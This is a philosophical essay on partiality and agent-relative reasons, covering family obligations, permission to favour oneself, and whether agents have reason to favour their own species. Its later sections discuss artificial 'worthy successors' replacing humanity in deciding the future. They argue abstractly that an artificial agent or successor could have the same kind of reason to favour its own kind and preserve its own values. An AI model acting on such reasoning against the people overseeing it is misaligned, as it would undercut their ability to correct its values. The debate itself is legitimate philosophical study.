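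Promises are a favourable case for Ross because a promiser has deliberately given someone a claim on him. It is harder to see how simply being someone's brother could create such a claim, and calling the principle self-evident does not explain it.

In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), Broad called the common-sense view *self-referential altruism*. It is altruistic because it requires people to give up some of their happiness, and occasionally their lives, for others. It is self-referential because people owe the most to those specially related to them, such as their parents, children and benefactors. Broad pictures each person at the centre of concentric circles. The most urgent obligations are to those in the innermost circle, and the outermost contains all the people and animals to whom one owes only "common humanity". On this view, the obligations ultimately rest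 on the special relations, so a mother should look after her son because he is her son, whether or not she does more good that way.

On Broad's measure, Maria's obligation to Leo is more urgent than her obligation to Nina if she should secure a certain minimum for Leo before she considers Nina. The higher the minimum, the greater the difference in urgency. This is not the same as giving Leo's interests extra weight throughout. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that there are 100 units of food, and that each parent treats the two children equally once their own child has the minimum. If the minimum is 40, both parents will be content with an even split. If it is 60, there isn't enough food, because Maria wants 60 for Leo and David wants 60 for Nina. So this kind of partiality leads to no conflict when there is plenty for everyone, but it doesn't prevent conflict over the single dose of medicine,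 because each child's minimum is the whole dose.

Broad also offers some evidence that these obligations are objective. He remarks that in the middle of a war, the saner citizens of England and Germany admit that Germans have a special obligation to Germany and Englishmen to England. An Englishman who was merely prejudiced in favour of England would not think that a German should sacrifice himself for Germany. This is a reasonable point against the idea that patriotism is *only* prejudice. But people in both countries may share a mistaken belief about loyalty, and Broad himself sketches how societies could have acquired such a belief by a kind of natural selection. He presents self-referential altruism as the view of common sense and doesn't commit himself to it.

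He is clearer about what it means for people's aims. Egoism gives each agent a separate ultimate end, but so does pure altruism, on which each person should promote the good of everyone *except* himself. The egoists' ends exclude one another, while any two of the altruists' ends largely overlap. In a village of a hundred people, Ruth and Omar would each aim at the good of ninety-nine people, and ninety-eight of these would be the same. So a theory can be thoroughly agent-relative and cause hardly any conflict. Self-referential altruism falls between egoism and pure altruism, because people have different families but share the outermost circle.

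### Permission to favour oneself

Parfit returned to Sidgwick's problem in *On What Matters* (2011), where he also argued that there are irreducible truths about what we have reason to do. He thought that when one act would be impartially better and another would be better for ourselves or for people close to us, we often have *sufficient reason* to do either, meaning that we don't have stronger reason to do anything else.

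Parfit differs from Sidgwick in letting us favour people close to us as well as ourselves. He also denies that people may always put themselves first, however small the benefit to them. Ruth might have sufficient reason to save her own life rather than the lives of several strangers, but not to spare herself a minute's discomfort rather than save a million people from agony.

He also thought that we can compare personal and impartial reasons only roughly. If Ruth may choose between saving her own life and saving five strangers, adding a sixth stranger does not have to settle the matter, as it would if the two reasons had been exactly equal in strength. This suggests that in a wide range of cases, someone who knew every moral truth could reasonably choose either way.

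Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, had earlier proposed a more precise rule in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). His *agent-centred prerogative* allows people to give extra weight to their own interests, up to some multiple *M*. A person may decline to bring about the best outcome if it is better overall by no more than *M* times what that person would lose by bringing it about.

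Suppose that *M* is 10 and that giving up her garden would lower Ruth's well-being by 5 units. She may keep the garden if giving it up would make the world better by 40 units overall, because 40 is less than 10 times 5, but she has to give it up if the improvement would be 60 units. Scheffler argued that a morality with this feature takes account of how people live, since our concern for our own lives is far out of proportion to their overall importance.

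Shelly Kagan objected in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984) that the prerogative allows too much. If I may keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger's life, then my losing $10,000 is bad enough to justify a stranger's death. But then I might also be allowed to kill an uncle to inherit $10,000. A defender of the prerogative can restrict it to failing to help and exclude doing harm. This fits most people's convictions, but it needs a separate argument, because Scheffler's original rationale is about the agent's losses, which are the same in both cases. The restriction could make the resulting conflicts much less dangerous, since Maria may run to the pharmacy and buy the dose but may not knock David down on the way.

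Parfit and Scheffler both describe partiality that is permitted. According to Ross and common sense, some partiality is also required. A permission allows conflicting aims without requiring them, as with the empty plot that Ruth and Omar both want, and this can make conflicts easier to settle. If parents are only permitted to put their own children first, Maria can agree to toss a coin, or even let David have the dose, without doing anything wrong.

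If instead Maria *owes* it to Leo to put him first, she can't simply give up his claim, any more than a trustee can give away someone else's money. Before agreeing to toss a coin, she would need to show that doing so is consistent with her duty, perhaps because it gives Leo the best chance she can fairly get for him. A neutralist who concedes only that Maria may favour Leo therefore concedes less than it seems.

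### Projects

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams argues that most people have *ground projects*, which may include a vocation, a cause or an attachment to someone, and which give them a reason to go on living. He thinks it is unreasonable to ask someone to give up such a project just because an impartial calculation goes against it, since that person would lose their reason for being in the world in which they are supposed to act morally.

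Williams adds a case about a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some moral philosophers would want him to think both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams remarks that this is "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

Williams did not accept the kind of realism discussed here, because he tied a person's reasons to that person's own motives. A realist can still adapt his idea into the principle that people have special reason to pursue the worthwhile projects they have built their lives around.

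One difficulty for the view that projects justify partiality is the indifferent parent. If David has never cared about Nina, looking after her is not among his projects, and he seems to have no more reason to do it than a passer-by has. A defender of the view can answer that projects explain one sort of special reason and that David's duty to Nina has a different source, such as his having brought a dependent person into the world. This is plausible, but it concedes that projects don't explain all partiality, and that they fail to explain one of the clearest cases.

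Whether people's projects bring them into conflict depends on what the projects are. Two doctors devoted to eradicating malaria might want exactly the same thing, and their partiality to their own projects would then bring them closer together. But if each also wants to be the one who finds the cure, they are in the same position as the egoists, because only one can succeed.

### Relationships and the people in them

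Other philosophers think the reason comes from the relationship itself. In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Scheffler argues that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of special reasons. Suppose Omar claims to value his friendship with Ruth but sees no more reason to visit her in hospital than to visit any other patient. We would doubt that he values the friendship, rather than Ruth's company or her usefulness. So if some relationships are worth valuing in this way, the people in them have special reasons to help each other.

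Niko Kolodny makes a related argument about love in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003). If Maria loved Leo because of his wit and kindness, she should be ready to transfer her love to any child who was wittier and kinder. She isn't, which suggests that her reason for loving him lies in their relationship, which no other child could share just by having better qualities. This account deals better with David, because it implies that he has a reason to value being Nina's father and fails to respond to it if he doesn't.

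One objection to the relationship account is that some bonds don't seem to justify favouring anyone. Members of a criminal gang have a long history of loyalty to each other, and racists feel a special bond with people of their own race. Scheffler and Kolodny can reply that only relationships worth valuing give rise to special reasons. The gang's loyalty helps its members to rob people, and having the same skin colour is hardly a relationship of that kind. This reply seems right, but it leaves the account incomplete, because we need to know which relationships are worth valuing before we know who has special reasons. People who agree about friends and children may disagree about compatriots, and still more about members of the same species.

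Simon Keller, in *Partiality* (2013), thinks that both accounts misidentify the source of the reason. When Leo is ill, Maria thinks about Leo, not about her projects or her relationship with him. Keller takes this experience to be a good guide and concludes that her reason comes from the value of Leo himself, as a particular person. On his view, the relationship is only an *enabling condition*, which means that it must be in place for Leo's value to give Maria this kind of reason, but it is not itself the reason. Similarly, a fire in a building gives me a reason to leave only if I am inside, but the reason is the fire.

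But Nina is worth just as much as Leo. If Leo's value is the whole ground of Maria's reason to help him, it is puzzling that she does not have the same reason to help Nina. Keller can answer that the same value may call for different responses from different people. Everyone should respect Leo and avoid harming him, but only people close to him have reason to cherish him and make his life their special concern. This answer may make the relationship part of the ground after all. Still, Keller's distinction is useful because it explains how Maria's partiality can rest on a relationship without being *about* it.

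Keller's account and the relationship account differ little in what they imply about shared aims. Maria's reason may consist entirely in the value of Leo, which David can see as well as she can. But the principle that determines who has this reason still mentions the agent, because it applies to people close to Leo. Maria would have reason to get the dose for Leo and David would have reason to get it for Nina, and these would be ultimate aims, not derived from something both parents want. Keller's account does change how the parents might see each other. Each is responding to a child whose full worth the other recognises, which may make a fair draw easier to accept.

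### Looking after one's own for everyone's sake

A neutralist can accept much of this behaviour and explain it differently. Broad says the neutralist would have to deny that special relations are the ultimate ground of special obligations, and then derive roughly the same obligations from the one duty to do the most good. The argument would be that each of us has limited power to help others, limited sympathy and limited knowledge of what others need, so there will probably be more good on the whole if each person looks after a small group instead of aiming directly at the greatest good.

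Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, developed the part of this argument that concerns knowledge. He holds that an agent should do what has the best *expected* result, given what she can reasonably believe. In his example, a doctor has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. One will certainly relieve it but not cure it completely. Of the other two, one would cure the patient and one would kill him, and the doctor can't tell which is which.

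If relief is worth 60 units, a cure 100 and death −1,000 (the numbers are invented), the safe drug has an expected value of 60. The expected value of each of the others is −450 (half of 100 plus half of −1,000). The doctor should prescribe the safe drug, although she knows that one of the others would do more good.

Helping one's own family is a bit like choosing the safe drug, because the benefit may be smaller but is more likely. Maria knows what frightens Leo and what he will eat, and she will be there next week to correct her mistakes. Suppose an afternoon spent on Leo has a 90 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good, and an afternoon spent on an unknown child has a 30 per cent chance of doing 20. The expected values are 9 and 6, so a perfectly impartial Maria would spend the afternoon with Leo. Jackson compares this to policing a football crowd. Officers who each take responsibility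 for one section may keep better order than officers who roam looking for the worst trouble, even though they all care equally about the whole crowd.

The derived obligations are only as strong as the facts that support them. If a reliable charity raised Maria's chance of helping the unknown child from 30 to 80 per cent, the expected value of doing so would be 16 units, and she should leave Leo with a babysitter. This conclusion isn't absurd, and many people who give to charities abroad probably accept something like it, but most parents don't understand their duties to their children this way.

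Michael Smith's *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (2009) describes a man called Bloggs who has $100 to give either to his own child or to a complete stranger. Bloggs believes that the stranger would buy something slightly more beneficial with it and that the consequences are otherwise identical, but he gives the money to his child. Jackson's explanation can't justify this choice, because Bloggs already believes the stranger would benefit more. Smith's immediate point is that the choice shows that Bloggs, like most of us, cares more about his own child. A neutralist has to add that Bloggs does something slightly wrong.

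The neutralist might say that we hesitate to criticise Bloggs because fathers who weigh up such cases tend to be worse fathers, so it would be a mistake to discourage his attitude. This may explain why we shouldn't blame him, but not why his choice seems perfectly all right, even to people who have accepted all the stipulations. Ross would say the same about his promise. Neutralists can reply that we are bad at taking such stipulations seriously, because in real life helping one's own child almost always has further good effects. This reply has some force, but it would be more persuasive if our judgement about Bloggs weakened as we thought more carefully about the stipulations, and it doesn't seem to.

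Another neutral argument for partiality depends less on knowledge. As Smith presents the nearest and dearest objection, the worry is that if many people acted to maximise neutral value, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, thereby reducing neutral value. A neutralist could take this as a reason to want most people to pursue personal projects with some enthusiasm. But this does not give every individual a reason to do so. If Ruth alone gave up her garden to earn money for a hospital, her life would be duller, but several other people might live longer.

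On any of these derivative views, people's ultimate aims do not conflict. Maria and David look after different children in the way that two police officers look after different sections of a crowd. One can test whether David's partiality is derivative by changing the medicine case so that the dose has a 90 per cent chance of saving Leo but only a 50 per cent chance of saving Nina. If his partiality is derivative, he should want Leo to have the dose as soon as he learns this. If it is basic, and he counts Leo's survival at a fraction *w* of Nina's, he will want Nina to have it as long as 0.5 is greater than 0.9 × *w*, or *w* is below about 0.56. Real parents might race for the dose in either case, since few people could switch off their love on receiving new evidence. But if the neutralist is right, David's feelings would then lead him away from what he has most reason to do.

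### Neutral values, relative reasons

Löschke (2020), in *Agent-Relative Reasons as Second-Order Value Responses*, tries to explain agent-relative reasons by agent-neutral values alone. His opponents think there can be no agent-relative reasons if all reasons come from value and all value is agent-neutral, since a neutral value would seem to give everyone the same reason. Löschke replies that people can respond to value at two levels, because an appropriate response to something valuable is itself valuable. When an agent acts on an agent-relative reason, she is responding appropriately to the neutral value of *her own* response.

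The idea might apply to Maria like this. Leo is valuable, and Maria's love is a fitting response to him. Her love is valuable too, as anyone can see. When she sits up with Leo all night, she is also living up to the value of her love for him. David can admire that love and try not to interfere with it, but he cannot live up to it, because it isn't his.

Broad had already pointed out that an act can add value to the world directly, as well as through its consequences. If self-sacrifice is good in itself, an act of self-sacrifice might make the world better even though it leaves people slightly worse off in total. Someone could use this idea to explain Maria's partiality by a shared aim, saying that everyone should try to produce as much valuable love as possible. But then Maria ought to neglect Leo if doing so would get two other parents to care for their children. Löschke's account avoids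 this result only if the right response to one's own love is to act on it, rather than to maximise love in general.

A critic will ask why it should matter that the response is one's own. If this matters in itself, Löschke seems to have put a relative element into the theory instead of explaining it. If it doesn't, Maria has the same reason to care about David's love as about her own. The best answer is probably that some responses to an attitude are possible only for the person who has it, as Maria's night at Leo's bedside suggests. A person can keep his own promises but can only encourage others to keep theirs, and love may be similar. If so, Maria and David could agree completely about what is valuable, with none of it valuable only relative to one of them, and each would still have special reason to get the dose for their own child.

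## Do agents have reason to favour their own species or kind?

Maria's partiality to Leo brings her into conflict with David and perhaps a few other parents. If people also have special reason to favour human beings as such, much larger conflicts are possible, though none has happened yet. Under a principle requiring all agents to favour their own species, every human being would favour humans, so the principle works like an agent-neutral one as long as all agents are human. It would bring agents into conflict only if agents of another kind could also act on it.

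### Williams's defence

Peter Singer calls it *speciesism* to care less about a being's interests just because it isn't human, and compares this attitude with racism. Bernard Williams (2006) defended our special concern for humans against this charge in *The Human Prejudice*. He agreed that human beings have no importance "from a cosmic point of view", but only because there is no such point of view, which means they can't be unimportant from it either. Someone who puts humans first need only mean that they are more important *to us*.

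Williams argues that favouring humans is not mere prejudice by comparing how people justify it with how they justify racism. Few racists have thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason for anything. When they had to justify themselves, they made false and self-serving claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. If we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what they are like. We could cite language or culture to justify favouring humans, but it is hard to see how having literature bears on whether we may kill insects to protect our crops. Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove his case, since a critic could say it only shows how deep the prejudice goes.

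Singer would give weight to the properties that make someone a *person*, such as self-awareness and rationality, rather than to being human, and would look for them in each individual. Williams asks why these properties should count if being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, we value humanity too. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, we are relying on the cosmic point of view again. A set of university teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, makes two good objections to this argument. First, a reason such as complex culture could also favour some animals over others, which "it's human" could not do. Second, someone who denies that humans matter more can make that judgement from a human point of view, as Williams does. So Williams may have shown that his opponents have no higher authority to appeal to, but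 not that they are wrong.

Williams also attacks the utilitarian idea of an impartial observer who takes in all suffering equally. He thinks anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) reports Singer's 2009 reply that his own observer would take in happiness as well, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect that observer to want this. Grau defends Williams by recalling Ivan Karamazov's question whether we would create a happy world if doing so required torturing one child to death. But Grau grants that creating a world differs from destroying one, and people who would refuse to create such a world might also refuse to destroy it. Williams is more convincing when he says that nobody could care equally about all the suffering in the world and stay sane. But this is a claim about what people can feel, and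 it doesn't settle what they have reason to do.

A moral realist can't simply take over this defence, because Williams tied reasons to people's motives. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu, in *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2009), complained that on such a view parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau answers that Williams let people acquire new concerns by reflecting on the ones they have. He adds a point that is more useful to a realist. If there are reasons that don't depend on motives, they could include a reason for humans to care about humanity. So a realist could hold that the following principle is simply true:

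*For any agent p and any being y: if y belongs to p's kind, then p has special reason to favour y.*

This principle is agent-relative, like the one about parents. It differs from the claim that humans matter more than other beings, which would give everyone, including non-humans, reason to favour us.

### Aliens who know better

According to Williams, the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, since no animal can offer a reason that appeals to its own species. He imagines visitors from space who can. If they wanted to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we would defend ourselves. His harder case involves aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and not bad-looking, and who have run peaceful societies much more successfully than we have. They have learned that too much cultural independence, or too much self-assertion by one species, leads to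 destruction. So they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

Some people would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to the Basques or any other people defending their identity against assimilation. He says that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea of the same sort, and that we already rely on it when we give special consideration to human beings.

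The collaborators would appeal to principles they share with the aliens. Williams points out that even if all rational beings could share the correct moral principles, these might not settle how we should live together, and the best we could do might be to agree not to attack each other and keep our distance. But if we had to live together, he sees no reason why the shared principles should protect our peculiarities.

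Williams then changes the case so that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history well, conclude that we can't be reformed and that things will never be better in this part of the universe until we are gone. People who regard loyalty to humanity as a prejudice might have to agree, and they couldn't be sure that any reluctance they felt wasn't the same prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

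Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever reach the aliens' conclusion. But if removing humanity really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should accept it and reject the instinct to side with our own species.

This answer assumes that what is right is the same for both sides. If agents have special reason to favour their own kind, humans could be right to resist even if the aliens were right to come. If they don't, Williams's question is out of place, like asking a judge which party in a lawsuit she supports. So we can't tell whether the question is fair until we know whether species loyalty is justified, and the story doesn't settle that.

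The aliens in the story want to remove us for the general good, not out of partiality to themselves, so the case sets human partiality against neutral reasons. Someone who believes in special reasons can still agree with Singer if the neutral reasons are strong enough. Maria and David would give up the dose to save the whole village, and humans might likewise have to give way if the alternative were misery for trillions.

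Savulescu accepts that people could justifiably resist being killed, because he thinks self-interest can give us reasons that compete with moral ones. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams asked whether a universal *morality* could justify resistance. Self-interest also wouldn't explain why people the aliens had promised to spare should fight for everyone else.

### Does this reasoning excuse racism?

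Singer's list of tribes includes race as well as species. If "she's one of us" is a good reason to favour a human being, a racist can say the same about people of his own race. Williams would reply that racists have actually relied on bad further reasons, and that the people they despised could speak for themselves. Savulescu thinks this difference is accidental, because we can imagine a racist who offers no pseudo-science and just says "because he's white". Grau objects that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in real life. But the imaginary racist is enough for Savulescu's purposes, because a racist's reason doesn't get better when he stops giving bad arguments for it. And the aliens *can* speak for themselves, so someone who favours humans over them can't appeal to animals' inability to do so.

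In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that Singer was too quick to call speciesism a prejudice. Singer insists that pain is pain, whoever has it, but Kagan asks what argument supports this. In a passage quoted by BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, he says it would be hard to find anything except intuition to support drawing a moral line between sentient and non-sentient beings. If Singer may rely on intuition there, perhaps a speciesist may too. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't answer the comparison with racism, because racists have intuitions as well.

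Kagan's view is *modal personism*, on which a being that could have been a person matters more than one that could not, even if it never becomes one. The bioethicist David DeGrazia has disputed this. Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2018) stays closer to Williams and defends the moral relevance of being human. On Kagan's view, how much a being matters is the same for everyone, so an alien who accepted the view would have as much reason as we do to give extra weight to a human with severe brain damage. Only a principle of loyalty would give humans and aliens different aims.

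### Is shared humanity like a family tie?

To defend species loyalty without defending racism, one has to find something about the relation between human beings that could justify favouring each other, as the relation between Maria and Leo does. In *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005), Jeff McMahan defends moral individualism, the view that how we should treat an individual depends on its own characteristics and not on the groups it belongs to. He can allow for special relations such as parenthood, but he doesn't think that merely belonging to the same species is one of them. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) reports his earlier view that even if it were, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans, without lowering the standard of treatment we owe to others.

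Mere resemblance is the weakest candidate for a reason to favour our own kind. Savulescu imagines our discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon, not carbon. He expects that we wouldn't much mind and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that the example concerns only the biologist's idea of a species, while Williams had in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which would include our silicon neighbours. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why they are included. The natural answer is that we have lived with them, loved them and argued with them. This reason is based on a shared life, so it could also apply to an alien who grew up here.

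If resemblance justified partiality, it would also justify favouring people of one's own race or sex. As Pugh and colleagues point out, someone who saved one drowning person and left two others could not justify this by saying that the one was of his own race or sex. If these similarities don't justify partiality, it is hard to see why having similar chromosomes should.

Mutual dependence is a better explanation of family duties, because Leo needs Maria and she may one day need him. But it doesn't hold among all humans, or only among humans. A shepherd depends on his dog far more than on people on a remote island, who may have no dealings with him. We do not depend on people who will live a thousand years from now, though they depend on us. At most, mutual dependence would justify loyalty to those we cooperate with, whatever their species.

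Pugh and colleagues tentatively base their own account on the remaining candidate, shared history. Chimpanzees share some of our past, but only other humans share the part in which our ancestors developed the capacities that distinguish us from other animals. Pugh and colleagues use two cases to work out how much this might matter. In the first, a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent alien are trapped in different rooms of a burning building, and you can save only one. Pugh and colleagues think you must save the alien, who is a person. In the second, the human is a person too, and they find it plausible that you may choose the human. So personhood carries more weight on their account, and shared humanity may decide between people with otherwise equal claims.

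Even this modest conclusion is open to doubt. Maria and Leo's history consists of things they did together, whereas no one alive took part in the evolution of language. What all humans share looks more like common descent. Races and nations can also claim a common past, so shared history alone can't distinguish species loyalty from racism. Pugh and colleagues therefore add Scheffler and Kolodny's condition that the attachment must itself be valuable. They consider Cottingham's suggestion that a partiality is justified if every plausible recipe for human flourishing has a place for it, which allows partiality to family but not to race. But this would make racism acceptable if it happened to help people flourish, so they look for a connection between partiality and flourishing that isn't accidental. They don't establish one for species, and they admit that Cottingham and Scheffler both doubted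 whether partiality to humanity made sense.

The analogy with family is therefore weak. People may have some reason to prefer a human being when other things are equal, but I don't think anyone has shown that they do. The best case for special concern may really be about the particular people, places and cultures they love, which would vanish with humanity.

### Other kinds would have the same reason

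If the modest conclusion is correct, a human rescuer may save the human from the burning building, and by the same principle an alien rescuer may save the alien. If the two rescuers reach the only ladder at the same moment, they are in Maria and David's position.

Humans could avoid this symmetry only by claiming that everyone should favour human beings. That claim is agent-neutral, like the principle that everyone should promote Caesar's welfare, and it would require humanity to have the special importance that Williams rejected. Someone who defends loyalty to our kind because it is *ours* has to accept the same loyalty in members of other kinds.

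As with the two groups that had 100 units to divide, weak partiality need not give either side much reason to fight. The danger would be greater if members of each kind overestimated how much partiality is justified, which is an easy mistake to make when it favours them.

It is also unclear where one kind ends and another begins. People who had greatly enhanced their intelligence would still share our history until they changed. Two copies of an artificial agent might resemble each other more closely than human twins do, but if resemblance gives humans no reason to favour each other, it gives the copies no reason either. If a shared life is what matters, an artificial agent that had lived among humans might have more reason to favour them than to favour a machine it had never met.

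Savulescu's view of enhanced beings is about what matters from everyone's point of view, and doesn't depend on loyalty. In the passages that Grau quotes, Savulescu suggests that moral status comes in degrees, that cleverer people have more of a right to live, and that we might have reason to create vastly superior beings "rather than continue the human line". If these claims are true, and no special reasons outweigh them, unenhanced humans should want the same outcome as their superiors, even if it is bad for the unenhanced.

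The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave two reasons for keeping human beings much as they are, that they are valuable creatures and that "they are us". Pugh and colleagues illustrate both with examples. We might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid to build a better one on the same spot, because the existing pyramid is worth preserving, and anyone could have that reason. The second is like the reason a family might have for keeping a shabby dining table because of the conversations they have had around it, which gives strangers no reason to keep it. Only the second reason is agent-relative.

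Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh both reasons. Pugh and colleagues add that some enhancements, such as slowing the loss of memory and strength in old age, would preserve what we value about ourselves. So even if partiality to humanity is justified, it can limit enhancement but not rule it out.

### Human values or worthy successors

Writers on the long-term future disagree over a similar choice. *Better Futures* (2025) is a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought on how to make the future better if humanity survives. In a later discussion of the series, Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, contrasted two outlooks. On the outlook he calls "humanity forever", a great future has to be recognisably human in its values. A future in which artificial successors made the decisions might seem empty, even if they reflected carefully on morality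 and did nothing we would find offensive. On the other outlook, a great future has to be radically different from the present, perhaps in who lives in it as well as in its values.

Moorhouse cites Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, as an example of someone who wants radical change. Faggella hopes for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we should be glad to let it determine the future instead of humanity. *Humanism for personhood*, an essay from the transhumanist think tank IEET, is less drastic. It calls a preference for humans over other persons "human-racism", but it argues for equal concern for persons of every kind, not for letting a successor determine the future.

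Faggella's position is about what is best for everyone. If he is right, an alien with no connection to either side should also want the successor to take over. The same is true of the IEET essay, since on its view any agent should give personhood the same weight.

People who want human values to last may think these values are the best ones. If so, they should also want a distant alien civilisation we will never meet to adopt them. Others may want human values to last because those values are *theirs*. They have no such wish for the aliens, and they should admit that an artificial successor could have the same sort of reason to preserve its own values. One reader in the discussion expected our descendants to be so different from us that the future would have no positive value on balance. That sounds like a judgement about what is good, but it would be hard to defend without explaining why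 being unlike us makes a life worth less.

If both camps are making claims about what is best for everyone, they disagree in belief, and anyone who learned the truth could give up the mistaken view. But if the friends of humanity are appealing to loyalty, they could accept everything Faggella says about the value of a successor and still have some reason to oppose it.

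## Must moral truth give everyone the same aims?

Loyalty to one's family, or to humanity, may be a mistake even if it seems reasonable. Several philosophers have argued that no genuine reason can belong to one person alone, so David must have just as much reason as Maria to want Leo to recover. If any of their arguments works, the central argument fails at step 2, the claim that true moral principles can give different agents reason to bring about different outcomes. Most of these philosophers were attacking egoism, but their arguments would also rule out special reasons to help one's own children.

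### Can something be good only for me?

G. E. Moore made the best-known attempt to show that moral truth must give everyone the same aims in *Principia Ethica* (1903), whose third chapter, *Hedonism*, attacks Sidgwick's view that egoism is rational. Hurka (2014), in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, places Sidgwick, Moore, Ross and Broad in a single school of Oxford and Cambridge philosophers. They broadly agreed that there are objective moral truths, but disagreed about whether those truths could give people different aims.

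Moore thought that the phrase "my own good" misled egoists. A pleasure can be mine, and so can an income. But the *goodness* of the pleasure can't be mine, any more than a thing can exist for one person only. So when I call something my own good, I can only mean that it belongs to me and that it, or my having it, is good. This gives him the following argument:

1. If I have reason to pursue my own happiness, then my happiness, or my having it, must be good.
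2. Goodness can't be private. Whatever is good at all is good absolutely, and not just for me.
3. If something is good absolutely, everyone who can promote it has the same reason to do so.
4. So everyone has as much reason to promote my happiness as I have.

Moore added that others have this reason only so far as they can act on it without losing something more valuable.

He also claimed that egoism contradicts itself. He took the egoist to hold that each person's happiness is the only good thing, which would mean that many different things are each the only good thing. This needn't worry Maria, because she doesn't think Leo's recovery is the only good thing. But the numbered argument is a problem for her, because if we replace "my happiness" with "Leo's recovery", it follows that David has as much reason as she has to get the dose for Leo.

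Sidgwick suggested that an egoist's happiness might be the ultimate end *for him*. Moore considered whether "for him" could mean that the happiness will belong only to the egoist, that pursuing it is the best way for him to serve the general good, or that he desires it or thinks it good. Moore is right that none of these gives the egoist a reason of the kind Sidgwick had in mind. But "for him" might also mean that it is specially fitting for a person to aim at what will be his. Moore replied that to call a relation fitting is just to say that its existence is good in itself, so the egoist's pursuit of his happiness would be one more good thing for everybody to promote.

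This reply is too quick. If it is fitting for Maria to care more about Leo than about Nina, other people may well have reason to be glad that she does. But the claim that it is fitting for Maria to care most about Leo seems to be mainly about how she should respond to him. Moore turns it into a claim about how good the world is with her response in it, and he gives no reason to think that the original claim has no meaning of its own.

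Moore also ridiculed Sidgwick's idea that God could reconcile self-interest with duty by rewarding the dutiful. He argued that if two principles contradict each other, no change in the facts can make them consistent. But Sidgwick's principles are claims about what it is reasonable for a person to do, and two such principles don't conflict in practice if the same act always satisfies both. Moore's objection would be good if both principles were claims about what the only good is.

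Broad answered Moore by rejecting step 3. He could agree that goodness isn't private, since he took "Smith's good" to mean the good experiences and dispositions that are Smith's. An egoist can admit that someone else's pleasure is exactly as good as a similar pleasure of his own, and deny only that he has a duty to produce good experiences no matter who will have them. This position contradicts Sidgwick's axiom that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally and not merely at a part of it, but it is consistent. Broad thought Moore had simply assumed that there is one state of affairs at which everyone ought to aim.

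In 1903 Moore could have defended step 3 as true by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he then held that "one ought to do *x*" just means that *x* will produce the most good possible. Bertrand Russell objected that this definition reduces "one ought to do what will produce the most good" to the empty remark that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. Moore had used the same sort of objection against people who defined "good" as "pleasant", and he soon gave up his definition. In *Ethics* (1912) he conceded that no argument could prove egoism false, although he still found its falsity self-evident.

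According to the encyclopedia article, Moore may not have been able to make this concession consistently. If goodness is a simple property, like being square, a thing can't have it from one point of view and lack it from another. If everything we ought to do also depends on this property, we all have the same ultimate aims. But Sidgwick defined the good as what one ought to desire, and there is no contradiction in saying that different people ought to desire different things. Smith, who once defended convergence, develops a similar idea in *Neutral and Relative Value after Moore* (2003), on which goodness is a relation between a thing and a person.

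Moore's argument assumes both that goodness is simple and the same for everyone and that all reasons derive from it. Someone who accepts both assumptions should be a neutralist. A realist who believes in special obligations can reject either one without contradiction, and Moore gives no independent argument against doing so.

### Must the right act do the most good?

Broad also gave an argument for neutralism that doesn't depend on Moore's view of goodness. On any other theory, he pointed out, it will sometimes be right to do less good than one could. Suppose Maria can either bring Leo 10 units of benefit at a cost of 8 to Nina, or bring him 8 units at a cost of only 1. The first choice produces 2 units on balance and the second produces 7. If Maria should consider only Leo, she should choose the first. If she should also give Nina's interests a weight of *w* relative to Leo's, she should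 still choose the first when 10 − 8*w* is greater than 8 − *w*, or when *w* is below about 0.29.

Many people find it self-evident that the right act is always the one that does the most good, and Broad thought that they would almost have to be neutralists. Altruists can partly avoid this conclusion, because the value of self-sacrifice can sometimes make up for an act's worse effects. Egoists have no similar argument, because nobody thinks that sacrificing others for one's own benefit has value in itself.

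A parent's partiality falls between these cases, since people do see value in a mother's devotion. That value might make the first choice better on balance if the difference were small. But here Maria's devotion would have to be worth more than 5 units, and devotion won't always be worth enough to make up the difference.

A believer in special obligations must therefore accept that it is sometimes right to do less good. Ross accepted this about promises, and his example of the 1,001 units suggests that most people do too. But if someone finds the opposite principle, that it is never right to do less good, more certain than any judgement about parents and promises, they have a respectable reason to be a neutralist.

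### Wanting everyone to win

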